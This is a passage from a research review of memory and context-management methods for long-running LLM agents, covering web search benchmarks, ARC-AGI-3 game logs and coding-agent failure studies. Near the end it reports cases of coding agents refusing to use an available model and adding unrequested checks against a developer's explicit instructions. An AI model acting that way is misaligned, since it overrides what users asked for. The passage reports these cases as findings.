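| Keep the last $k$ steps | 51.5 | 61.2 | 37.2 | 38.2 | 45.0 | 34.2 |
| Rolling summary | 53.5 | 59.0 | 37.5 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 35.2 |
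| SAM | 56.5 | 64.2 | 38.2 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 37.2 |

The BrowseComp and HLE scores come from random samples of 200 questions. SAM's lead over the rolling summary on BrowseComp is about six questions with GLM-4.7 and five with Qwen. A score of 55% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points as an estimate of performance on the full benchmark. The comparison between methods is more precise than that because they all ran on the same questions, but Hu and colleagues give no error bars. SAM came first with both models on all four benchmarks, which is more convincing than any single gap. (The fourth is WideSearch, which requires broad searches that collect a lot of evidence.) The ranking of the simpler methods varied by benchmark.

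On HLE, SAM scored 3.2 points higher than keeping everything with Qwen, but only 1.0 point higher, or two questions, with GLM-4.7. HLE questions depend more on knowledge and reasoning than on gathering evidence over many web pages, so a memory system has less to improve.

### How much of the lead comes from recall

SAM has two things the rolling summary lacks, recall and a specially trained memory model. In the rolling-summary condition, the main model writes its own summaries without this training. When Hu and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning stage, SAM's BrowseComp score with GLM-4.7 fell from 56.5 to 54.5, only a point above the summary. Its average lead over the summary on the four benchmarks fell from 2.4 points to 1.0, and it scored slightly lower than the summary on HLE and WideSearch. Even without reinforcement learning, a larger memory model with 27 billion parameters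 did almost as well as full SAM. More than half of SAM's lead with GLM-4.7 therefore depended on the quality of the memory model.

A second experiment, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on BrowseComp, kept SAM's stored pages the same and changed only how the agent retrieved information. One variant had a rolling summary and no recall, one returned the most recent pages regardless of the agent's goal, and one returned the chosen pages in full instead of an extract. All three did worse than SAM, and returning the most recent pages was barely better than keeping everything. Hu and colleagues conclude that recall guided by a goal is the main source of SAM's gains.

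The experiment supports that conclusion, but it breaks down a difference of only 6.2 points, or about 12 questions, between SAM and keeping everything with this model. The variant with full pages also puts up to 32,000 tokens per page back into the context, and the extra length may be why it did worse. Its result shows that extracts work better than raw pages, but it doesn't show that the goal is what makes an extract good.

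Hu and colleagues also grouped the BrowseComp runs by length, into 21–40, 41–80 and more than 80 rounds. SAM was ahead of every other method in each group, including the rolling summary in runs of more than 80 rounds. This is consistent with summaries gradually losing details. But the method partly determines the number of rounds, since an agent that finds the answer sooner stops sooner. The same group may therefore contain easier questions for one method than for another.

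In one example run, on a question about a historian, the agent spent about 50 rounds on candidates such as J. M. Barrie, James Joyce and William Blake. SAM's cues listed each candidate with the clue he failed to match, so the agent didn't have to investigate him again. Around round 60 it came across Robert Graves, called the memory tool and correctly answered Leopold von Ranke. The goal it gave the tool already mentioned von Ranke, so this recall helped it check an answer it had already found.

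In the other run, the agent had to identify a sports documentary series and chose the wrong one early. The cue recorded an alternative and several contradictions. When the agent used recall, it asked only how to complete the chain of clues for the series it had chosen. The extract repeated the contradictions, but the agent still gave the wrong answer, with 80% confidence. The correct series was not in the store because the agent had never looked at it.

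### Why keeping everything scored worst

The agent that kept its whole history came last on both versions of BrowseComp, even though it had all the information available to the other agents. Hu and colleagues don't report how many of its runs reached the 128,000-token limit, but two other studies suggest that running out of room was not the main cause.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran GLM-4.7 five times on each of 100 BrowseComp questions, with its full window of about 200,000 tokens and up to 100 turns. When the agent kept its whole history, 58.2% of runs ended with it giving up or giving a wrong answer that it had described as uncertain in its reasoning, usually long before the window was full. None of the whole-history runs ended because the agent ran out of tokens or turns.

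The second study used a 128,000-token window, as Hu and colleagues did. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, split an agent's success rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{gives an answer}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{gives an answer}).$$

Agents that kept everything usually reached an answer more often than agents using any other method, but their answers were usually the least reliable. Some of Hu and colleagues' runs may still have hit the context limit, but given these results, overflow probably doesn't explain most of the 13-point gap between keeping everything and SAM.

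Xia and colleagues think the record of failed searches discourages the model. They had a language model label whether the agent was making progress at each step. Among runs of similar length, those with more unproductive steps more often ended with the agent giving up or giving an uncertain wrong answer. Question difficulty could partly explain this, since hard questions produce both more failed searches and more failed runs. But giving up was also common in failed runs on questions that the model usually solved. Asking the agent to keep searching barely lowered the rate, from 58.2% to 57.8%. Similarly, a long record of betrayals made some models less cooperative in repeated games.

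Shortening the history changed how GLM-4.7's runs ended:

| Treatment of old history | Correct | Gave up, or wrong and unsure | Ran out of turns or room | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0.0% | 27.7 |
| Drop tool outputs older than three turns | 42.0% | 39.0% | 5.8% | 50.3 |
| Drop all tool outputs but the latest | 46.0% | 33.6% | 10.2% | 46.3 |
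| Rolling summary | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 62.8 |

With a rolling summary, the agent almost never gave up. The share of runs ending that way fell by 56.8 percentage points, the share ending in a correct answer rose by 15.2, and the share that ran out of turns or room rose by 41.6. The agent also made more than twice as many tool calls. Xia and colleagues therefore think these methods mainly make the agent search for longer.

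Other ways of searching more also help, as expected if this explanation is right. Xia and colleagues ran a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, several times on each question with its full history and took the most common answer. This scored 52.7% on BrowseComp, or 62.3% when they first discarded runs in which the agent gave up or was unsure. The best method for shortening the history scored 54.0% in single runs. Repeated runs can require many more searches, but on benchmarks where models gave up less often, they matched or beat shortened histories for the same number of tool calls. The study excluded closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because their reasoning is hidden, so its results don't show whether those models give up in the same way.

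A short history doesn't have to mean more searching, though. *Lost in the Maze* reports that o3, an older OpenAI model, reached 56% on BrowseComp with periodic summaries, using four to six times fewer tool calls than other open-source frameworks. The paper's framework also changed the search tools, so these results can't be attributed to the summaries alone.

### Starting again from the question

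The most drastic treatment is to delete the whole history once it reaches a set length and restart with only the original question. If memory were the key to BrowseComp, this "discard-all" method should do badly. Feng and colleagues compared it with milder methods on 200 BrowseComp questions, allowing up to 400 turns:

| Treatment of old history | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Tongyi-DR-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
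| Keep everything | 39.5 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Keep the last 5 turns | 52.5 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Rolling summary | 48.0 | 48.5 | 55.0 |
| Discard all and restart | 50.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |

Restarting beat the rolling summary with all three models. Each attempt is short and so less likely to reach an answer, but the agent can make several. If each attempt had a 40% chance of producing an answer and the attempts were independent, at least one of four would produce an answer with probability $1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87$. Restarting also removes the record of failed searches before it can lead to a weak answer.

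Other groups report similar gains. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on GLM-4.7's successor, reports a BrowseComp score of 55.3% without context management and 62.0% when the agent kept only its last five rounds in full. Adding a restart whenever the context passed 32,000 tokens raised the score to 75.9%. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports that restarts added 10.6 points on BrowseComp. It suggests that an overflowing context is often a sign of a poor early search plan, which a restart lets the agent abandon.

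Given these results, SAM's BrowseComp scores mostly measure how well it uses its search budget, and only partly whether it can recover early cues. An agent that deletes its history still has the question, which contains all the requirements, and can find the same web pages again. Forgetting therefore slows it down but seldom makes the task impossible, whereas an agent that forgets the sign in a T-maze can't recover it. SAM may still be better than full restarts, which Hu and colleagues did not test.

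Restarts should work less well when one attempt is too short to find the answer. On *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of harder searches, restarts combined with a check before answering raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 6.8 points to 16.8%, compared with a 14.0-point gain on BrowseComp. Results on WideSearch also suggest limits to discarding history. In Hu and colleagues' tests with Qwen, keeping everything scored 65.6, dropping old tool outputs scored 64.7, keeping the last $k$ steps scored 65.3, and SAM scored 69.1. According to Hu and colleagues, many WideSearch questions require evidence from much earlier rounds, so SAM's gain there is better evidence for recall than the larger gains on BrowseComp.

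### Rebuilding the workspace each round

Recall is useful only if the agent may need its old history again. Some researchers argue that it won't if it always has a good account of its current situation. In principle they are right, because an agent with an information state loses nothing by forgetting the history that produced it.

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, apply this idea to web research. In each round, the model sees only the question, a report of its findings so far, and its last action with the result. It then writes some reasoning, a new version of the report and its next action. The harness deletes everything else and builds the next workspace from these parts:

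$$s_{t+1} = (\text{question},\ \text{new report},\ \text{latest action},\ \text{its result}).$$

The workspace stays small however long the search lasts. It is Markov by construction, but this doesn't make it a sufficient summary. Chen and colleagues state that the workspace contains all the information relevant to the decision, which is true only if the report keeps that information. The model rewrites the report every round, so it can lose details like any other rolling summary.

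Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to work this way, and it scored 37.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 25.4% for the same model trained on the same data with one growing context. Over six benchmarks, IterResearch led by an average of 12.6 points with reinforcement learning and 9.0 points when trained only by imitation. The agent with the growing context had a window of 64,000 tokens, and IterResearch had 40,000. The experiment therefore shows that rebuilding the context works better than letting it grow when the window is fairly small, but it is weaker evidence about models that can read several times as much.

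Part of IterResearch's advantage came from how it searched. When Chen and colleagues replaced some of the growing-context agent's training data with IterResearch runs, that agent's average score rose by 5.4 points, even though it still kept its full history.

The method also works without training. Used as a prompt, it raised o3's BrowseComp score by 12.7 points and DeepSeek-V3.1's by 19.2, compared with ReAct, the usual method of appending every step to one context. Raising the limit from 2 to 2,048 turns increased accuracy on 200 BrowseComp questions from 5.5% to 50.1% according to the paper's results section, or from 3.5% to 42.5% according to its abstract. Most of the improvement came between limits of 16 and 128 turns, and the agent used only 80 turns on average at the highest limit. This again fits the view that agents do better on BrowseComp when they can keep searching without filling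 their context.

No controlled experiment compares IterResearch with SAM. Hu and colleagues list IterResearch's published score next to their own, but the underlying models are different. A fair test would run both designs on the same model and use questions that sometimes depend on a detail that looked unimportant when the agent first read it.

### Explicit Markov states in training

The strongest evidence that old history can be harmful comes from puzzles in which the current state is known exactly. Yuan and Xie (2026) point out in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* that reinforcement learning for language models usually treats the full sequence of past outputs as the state, whereas a chess program uses the current board. Many sequences of moves lead to the same board, and a model given only the moves has to learn that those sequences are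 equivalent.

They trained small language models on three grid puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (filling a grid subject to inequalities). One version saw the starting board and all its moves since then, another saw only the current board, and a third saw every board and move so far, including the current board. The table gives the share of puzzles solved:

| Model and input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
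|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, moves only | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, all boards and moves | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, current board only | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, moves only | 0.0% | 1.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all boards and moves | 83.0% | 43.6% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, current board only | 86.0% | 89.7% | 79.8% |

Most of the gain came from showing the model the board, so it didn't have to work out the position from the moves. But removing the history as well helped in all six cases, by 3 to 46 points. The full record contains everything in the current board, so the model lost no information by seeing it. Yuan and Xie suggest that the history gave the model misleading patterns to learn, much as robots trained by imitation learn to copy their previous action.

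They also prove guarantees for the two kinds of training. With moves only, the bound on the loss depends on how well the model's experience covers the possible sequences of moves, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. With states, it depends on coverage of the states, of which there may be far fewer. There is a price if another model has to predict the next state and gets it wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. For a task of $H$ steps, this adds

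$$2H^3\varepsilon$$

to the bound. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the extra term is 2 for a task of 10 steps, where the maximum total reward is 10. For 30 steps it is 54, more than the maximum of 30, so the guarantee says nothing unless the predictions are more accurate. Comparing two upper bounds also doesn't prove that one method needs more data than the other, though the models did learn faster from states in the experiments.

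The puzzles suit this approach because their rules guarantee that the board contains everything relevant, so they have no early cues. Yuan and Xie also made the models output each move without reasoning first, because a model that reasons tends to work out future boards. Showing only the current state made little difference with imitation alone, so the benefit is mainly for reinforcement learning.

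Yuan and Xie propose using the current code and its error messages as the state in programming, and the results proved so far as the state in mathematics. That would work as long as nothing outside the code or the proof affects the next step. A web research agent has no ready-made state like a puzzle board, so it has to write its own. The puzzle results therefore give good reason to remove history that the current state makes redundant, but they don't help an agent recognise which history is redundant.

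### Separating memory errors from other errors

A failed search may be due to poor memory, poor reasoning or a poor choice of search terms, and a final score doesn't distinguish them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemGym*, run the same reasoning model on the same tasks with and without a memory method and call the difference the *memory gain*. The memory methods in this table shorten the history once it reaches 100 messages or 32,000 tokens:

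| Tasks | Model and memory | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code (1,041 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5, summary | 42.8% | 42.8% | 0.0 |
| Repairing code (1,003) | Haiku 4.5, summary | 44.0% | 43.0% | −1.0 |
| Repairing code (1,003) | GPT-OSS-120B, summary | 22.3% | 19.1% | −3.2 |
| Customer service (288) | Haiku 4.5, summary | 50.0% | 58.7% | +8.7 |
| Customer service (288) | Haiku 4.5, structured notes | 57.6% | 60.1% | +2.5 |
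| Using web applications (140) | Haiku 4.5, summary | 34.3% | 35.0% | +0.7 |
| Using web applications (140) | Haiku 4.5, structured notes | 34.3% | 38.6% | +4.3 |

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily the agent can recover what it forgets. In programming tasks, progress is saved in files the agent can reread. In customer service, the user's request may exist only in an earlier turn. The explanation is plausible, but the customer-service figures are unstable. Without memory, Haiku 4.5 scored 50.0% in one comparison and 57.6% in the other, a difference nearly as large as the biggest gain. The 4.3-point gain on web applications amounts to six tasks.

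The paired design also can't fully isolate memory. A memory method changes what the model sees, so the model takes different actions and has a different history to remember. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the memory gain measures the effect of adding a memory module to a given model and doesn't cleanly measure memory as a separate ability.

For a purer test, Xu and colleagues built questions around *memory-only facts*, which the agent can't look up again. Some questions concern software bugs. For these, a language model checks which facts someone could rediscover by reading the code, and each question set must contain at least two important facts that can't be rediscovered that way. The rest are research questions that require a chain of facts from different documents. Leading models could answer 70 to 85% of these from their training, so the researchers replaced the names, numbers and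 dates with invented ones.

On the longest chains, with five or six links, a model without memory scored 0.009 out of 1. The best memory system, A-Mem, which links related notes to each other, scored 0.518, and BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 0.425. On three-link chains, BM25 did better, scoring 0.808 to A-Mem's 0.709. A-Mem may have done better on the longest chains because a fact in the middle of a long chain may share few words with the question, so a keyword search misses it, while a link from another note may lead to it.

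These scores show that forgetting hurts performance when the agent can't find the facts again, which BrowseComp can't show. But they shouldn't be used to compare notes with a full context, because the choice of questions favours notes. Xu and colleagues kept a research question only if a model given the right notes did at least as well as one given the whole text.

Xu and colleagues test single acts of forgetting by replaying recorded coding runs from the moment the harness shortened the history, altering what the model sees, and checking whether its next action changes. They used such replays and other labels to train a small classifier to predict whether a shortening is harmful. On new coding runs, it correctly ranked a harmful case against a harmless one 98.5% of the time. On other memory methods and on web tasks, its overall performance was close to guessing, so which omissions are harmful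 seems to depend heavily on the task.

Hsu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Organize then Retrieve*, separate two effects that the memory gain combines. Their system keeps notes in folders, with links to the raw records. They run each training task once with the full history and once with the notes. If the agent succeeds only with the full history, the notes probably left something out. If it succeeds only with the notes, the full history probably misled or overloaded it. The memory gain could be zero even if there are many cases of both kinds. A language model compares the two runs and uses the differences to improve the instructions for taking notes.

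One run of each is not enough to classify a task reliably, though. If an agent succeeds half the time under either treatment and the runs are independent, it would succeed only with the full history in a quarter of cases and only with the notes in another quarter, by chance alone. Repeating each run several times would show which differences persist.

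## Game-playing agents given a complete, searchable log

A web research agent can usually find a forgotten page again, but an agent playing a game with hidden rules has to use up moves to repeat an old experiment, and the situation that made it informative may be gone. One way to keep this evidence is to write every move and its result to a file that the agent can search with code. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and on NetHack, a dungeon exploration game.

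### Games whose rules the agent has to discover

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has six to ten levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the agent can move in four directions, click on a cell, undo a move or reset the level. Nobody tells it the goal or what the actions do, so it has to work out both by playing. Each new level can also introduce objects and conditions.

In the game g50t, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the path the agent has just taken, so the agent's moves before a rewind determine where the ghost will be many steps later. Later levels require several ghosts to hold switches down at the right moments. A move that seemed pointless can also later help the agent choose between two explanations of how ghosts behave.

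The score for a level depends on the number of actions the agent took, $a$, compared with a human baseline, $h$:

$$\min\left((h/a)^2,\ 1.15\right).$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels have more weight, and a game's total can't exceed 100%. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions, so looking up an old result doesn't affect the score, while repeating the experiment lowers it.

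A game of NetHack can last more than 10,000 actions, and death is permanent. Fox and colleagues had an agent play five games in a row from the same random seed, so knowing about a mistake in the first game could help it in the fourth.

### Writing everything down and searching it later

PRO-LONG adds only a log file to an ordinary coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. After every action, the harness appends an entry with the action's number, the level, the attempt, the score, the agent's plan, the action itself and the resulting board. It never summarises or deletes an entry. The agent searches the file and writes a list of up to 20 actions, which the harness carries out before returning control to the agent.

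Five hundred actions produce 500 boards of 4,096 cells, or more than two million characters. Some logs of g50t ran to over 320,000 lines. The agent can't read all of that, but it can search for every change in the score, or write a program that finds every step at which an object moved. PRO-LONG's agent can therefore find details that didn't seem important when the harness logged them, whereas SAM's agent finds its stored pages through cues written in advance.

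One of the agents wrote a program that replayed every logged action to test its current theory of the game. A simplified version of g50t shows how such a test works. Suppose the player presses right, up, right and right, starting from square 0 of a corridor. A wall blocks the second move, so the player is on squares 1, 1, 2 and 3 after the four presses. The player then rewinds and makes four more moves while a ghost repeats the path. The agent considers two rules:

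| Rule | Ghost's square after each of the four moves |
|---|---|
| The ghost repeats the squares the player visited, without pauses | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| The ghost repeats the buttons the player pressed, including blocked ones | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

The program starts with the first logged board, applies the first logged action under one of the rules, and compares its predicted board with the next logged one. It repeats this for each action until the two boards differ. If the log has the ghost on square 1 after the second move, the first rule fails there and the second passes. Which rule is right matters if square 3 has a switch, because the ghost reaches it one move later under the second rule. A summary would probably have left out the blocked press, which looked like a wasted move.

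A rule that passes this test may still be wrong, because another rule could also fit everything the agent has seen and differ only in situations it hasn't met. The agent then needs a new experiment to tell the two rules apart, and the log can at least show which experiments it has already done.

### Scores with and without the log

Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with the same coding agent without a log. That agent received the current board in its prompt, had a context of about 250,000 tokens, and could save notes and programs between calls. Both played the 25 public games with at most 500 actions each. The table gives average scores for GPT-5.5:

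| Log | Tools and saved files | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | All tools; files wiped after every call | 19.9% |
| None | All tools; files kept | 24.0% |
| Full | Reading only | 23.1% |
| Full | Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Full | Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Full | All tools; files wiped after every call | 40.7% |
| Full | All tools; files kept | 41.2% |

The log raised the score by 17 points, and Fox and colleagues found gains of 16 to 21 points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. With the log, the agent hardly needed notes of its own. Wiping its files after every call lowered its score by half a point, compared with four points for the agent without a log. It used only 4.6% of its tool calls to write such files, while the agent without a log used 30.3%.

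PRO-LONG's score changed little when the harness compacted the agent's context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, while the agent without a log got worse. The shorter context nearly halved the number of tokens the model read, but it didn't save money because a smaller share of those tokens qualified for the discount on recently processed text.

On a standard scale of how far a player gets in NetHack, agents using GPT-5.6 had made 24.5% progress after five games with the log and 13.5% without it. Several agents with the log scored below 5% in their first game or two and then reached 20 to 40%, while most of those without it stayed near the bottom. Each condition had ten series of five games, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Because the seed is shared, a log may also contain facts about one particular dungeon. Some of the improvement could therefore come from knowing what lies ahead,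 which would not help in a new dungeon.

### Where the log matters

The gain from the log varied widely between games. In ft09, the player recolours boxes to match a pattern that is usually visible on the board. Agents did well with or without the log, as they did in cd82, because the current board contains most of what they need.

In m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. The agent wrote its own model of the game, extended it as new levels added switches, and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. m0r0 alone accounts for 2.6 points of the 17-point difference in the overall average. In g50t, the game with ghosts, the agent scored up to 56.3% with the log.

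Fox and colleagues conclude that the log helps most when the current board does not determine how the game will behave. Their examples fit this conclusion well, but they cover only a few games and were discussed after the scores were known. A stronger test would have people rate how much each of the 25 games depends on the past before they see any results.

### Memory or computing

Both agents in the main comparison could run Python, so access to code can't explain the gap between them. An agent that could read the log but not run code scored about the same as one that had Python and no log, so the gain depends on having both. Without a score for an agent that had neither, we can't tell how much each contributed.

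The log also makes recent information easier to use. Without the log, the agent has to copy a board of 4,096 characters into a file before a program can analyse it, and it receives only the last board after a batch of up to 20 actions. The log holds the board after each action. About half of the agent's calls to the log read the latest entries. Easier access to recent boards would help even in a game without early cues. Fox and colleagues tried a no-log agent that fetched the board through a tool, which could also return the frames from the latest batch. It scored 3.0 points higher than the usual no-log agent, so the missing boards probably explain only a small part of the gap.

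Comparing PRO-LONG with a version whose log kept only the last 25 actions gives better evidence about distant memory. Both versions had the recent boards in the same convenient form, so any advantage of the full log must come from older entries. Fox and colleagues plot the limited version's scores without stating them, and report that a fuller log improved performance by a large amount. The gap widened when they took the best of several runs, which suggests that the older entries let the agent solve some games it otherwise couldn't.

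The replay test itself seems less important than having the data and the means to analyse it. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four agents that all had Python and a record of their observations. One only had to keep a written description of the game. At the other extreme, the agent had to maintain a simulator, simplify it regularly and check it by replaying the whole record. The scores on the public games were as follows:

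| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Simulator, simplification and replay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | 98.8% |

The full set of requirements always helped, but a better model or more reasoning often helped more. In the first four rows, the full set used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price. Requiring a simulator without the replay check lowered GPT-5.5's score at both levels of effort. The agents with a written description could still write small programs when they needed them, and Rodionov suggests some may have made their own checks. The last two rows come from a later version of the system, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. Their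 scores exceed PRO-LONG's partly because Rodionov allowed 1,500 actions per level.

Two related methods use code to read long texts. In a recursive language model, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced in 2025, the text stays outside the model's context in a Python session. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text and can pass those parts to further language model calls. Cao and colleagues (2026) have ordinary coding agents process long texts. PRO-LONG also uses code to read the agent's own history, but without the further model calls. The main difference is that a document is complete before anyone asks about it, while a game log contains only the results of actions the agent chose to take. Searching the log can't reveal what a button does if the agent never tried it.

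### Old rules in new levels

An agent can use a complete log to check what happened, but not to confirm that an old rule still applies. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) ran PRO-LONG's loop seven times with three models and examined every file the agents wrote.

The agents added to their notes but never removed claims that turned out to be wrong. In one game, the notes first described the player as occupying two cells. A later "correction" changed this to one cell, and 80 actions after that a "major revision" changed it back to two. The first description had been right, and all three entries remained in the file. Such contradictions did little harm because the agent could check the log. An earlier agent that Wu and colleagues built could not do this. It condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106, filed a guess about a movement limit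 under "confirmed mechanics", and treated it as fact from then on.

The worst mistakes involved rules that had been true in earlier levels. In m0r0, the horizontal control that brings the two blocks together in level 4 reverses in level 5 and changes back in level 6. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into level 5. Replaying level 4 couldn't expose the error, because the rule was correct there. In two of the runs, it then rewrote its program so that the direction had to be supplied each time. In level 6 of those runs, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it only changed the stored value, so it made the same mistake again in level 6.

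Agents face the same difficulties in the Endless T-Maze, where each new sign replaces the last. But m0r0 has no sign, so the agent has to suspect that the rule has changed and test whether it has.

The agent's ability also limits what it gets from a log. The three Opus 5 runs scored between 96.9% and 99.95%. Three runs with Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, scored between 6.8% and 8.4% with the same kind of log. The Qwen runs also used different prompts and limits from the Opus runs, so model size may not be the only reason for the gap.

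Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, took the opposite approach to PRO-LONG in the card game Slay the Spire 2. For each decision, the harness builds a new prompt from the current state, the relevant rules, summaries of earlier games and written strategy guides, so the agent never sees its raw history. The agent won three of ten games with neither summaries nor guides and six of ten with the guides, a difference that could easily be chance. It also won six of ten with both. The game's rules are known and most of its state can be given as text, so the agent needs a log less than an ARC-AGI-3 player does. Cheng and colleagues leave a matched comparison with a growing history to future work.

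### Variation, cost and familiar games

An agent's score on the same game can vary widely between runs. GPT-5.5 with the log averaged 41.2% over five runs, but taking its best run on each game gives 60.1%. In Rodionov's study, the agent with replay checks scored 85.9% on one game with GPT-5.5 at lower effort, but 4.8% at extra-high effort. Small differences between systems are therefore weak evidence that one is better when each has played every game only once. Fox and colleagues' 17-point gain is much larger than the uncertainty of about 3.5 points they give for the score with the log. That uncertainty covers chance variation between runs on these 25 games, and a different set of games could give a different gain.

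Running PRO-LONG with GPT-5.5 costs about $36 per game at list prices, or roughly $890 for all 25 games. WorldModeler, an earlier agent by Rodionov that maintains a simulator, scored slightly higher than PRO-LONG (45.1%) but used 5.8 times as many tokens. With Fable 5 and a limit of 2,000 actions, PRO-LONG averaged 94.6% for about $1,500, including $298 for one difficult game.

All these scores come from public games, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, intended as an easier demonstration set. GPT-5.5 was released after the games, so its training data may include them. That is a serious problem for claims about general ability, but less so for the comparison between agents with and without a log, since both use the same model. Prior exposure would probably make the log's benefit look smaller, because an agent needs the log less if its model has already learned the game's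 rules.

### Current scores without a searchable log

The newest models can solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 without a complete log. The benchmark's original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 boards. With this harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on a set of unpublished games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

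OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it. The model also wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI kept the reasoning first and added the summaries afterwards, but it gives a score only for the two changes together, so the gain can't be credited to better memory of old observations alone. Keeping the reasoning also meant that the model didn't have to work out the game again at every move.

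ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar comparison on the unpublished games. In one harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it keeps its private reasoning, and the system condenses long conversations:

| Reasoning effort | Chosen notes | Kept reasoning and condensed history |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
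| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the second kind of harness. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with PRO-LONG. It gives no score for that run but describes the tools the model built, including a program that checked the model's predictions against its observations. Because the other harness already scored 99.9%, a log could barely improve the result on these games.

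A condensed history can work this well because the games have few rules. Once an agent understands how ghosts move, it no longer needs the moves it learned from, so a short text can replace thousands of boards. The limit on summaries written in advance applies to details that don't follow from a rule, and a game designed for people to solve from scratch has few such details. NetHack has more, such as where the stairs were and what each item did, but so far the evidence there comes from a small number of games.

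## Forgotten requirements in coding and customer-service agents, and reminders against them

An agent that forgets a rule of an ARC-AGI-3 game can often rediscover it by playing, but a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation. If a programmer says at the start not to touch the database, and the harness drops that sentence when it shortens the history, the agent can't recover the instruction from the code. Agent records contain many failures that look like this, but showing that forgetting caused them requires an experiment.

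### Labels on failed runs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests. The runs came from seven models in three harnesses. For each run, the researchers looked for the decisive error, meaning the one that determined the failure, and for its cause. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels. Two people then independently read the whole run, checked the evidence and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.78 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

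In 14.9% of the runs, or about 176, the agent ignored or forgot an explicit requirement. Twice as many runs (30.7%) failed because the agent acted on an unchecked assumption, and 24.0% failed because it lacked some knowledge. Once a run could no longer succeed, 15% of the agents mostly repeated the same approach, for a median of 17 more steps.

Half of all decisive errors had happened by step 7, when the task description was probably still in the context. This suggests that distance from the task description was often not the problem. But the step-7 figure covers every kind of error, and neglected requirements may come later than the rest.

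Studies that use other failure labels report different results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts ignored task instructions at 11.8% and lost conversation history at 2.8% in its agents' runs. Repeated steps were the most common failure label, but they were a poor sign of forgetting because they appeared in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An agent may repeat a step for a good reason, such as running a test again after changing the code. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), which covers more than 3,100 runs, names forgetting and poor planning as the main failures as tasks get longer.

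*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 38.3% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted, it broke an explicit constraint. These violations did not necessarily involve forgetting. In one example, an agent refused to use an available model because its own knowledge was out of date. In another, an agent added checks to a script that the developer had asked it to keep minimal.

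*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has separate labels for information missing from the model's input and information the model overlooked. Zhao and colleagues' label for neglected requirements covers both.

The most important number is how often the same agent would have broken the same requirement with it in view, and even a perfect label doesn't provide that. Suppose agents break a rule in 20% of runs after the harness has shortened their history. If they also break it in 15% of runs with the rule in front of them, forgetting explains only 5 of the 20 percentage points. A collection of failed runs also omits runs where an agent lost a requirement but met it anyway.

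### Two accounts of lost information

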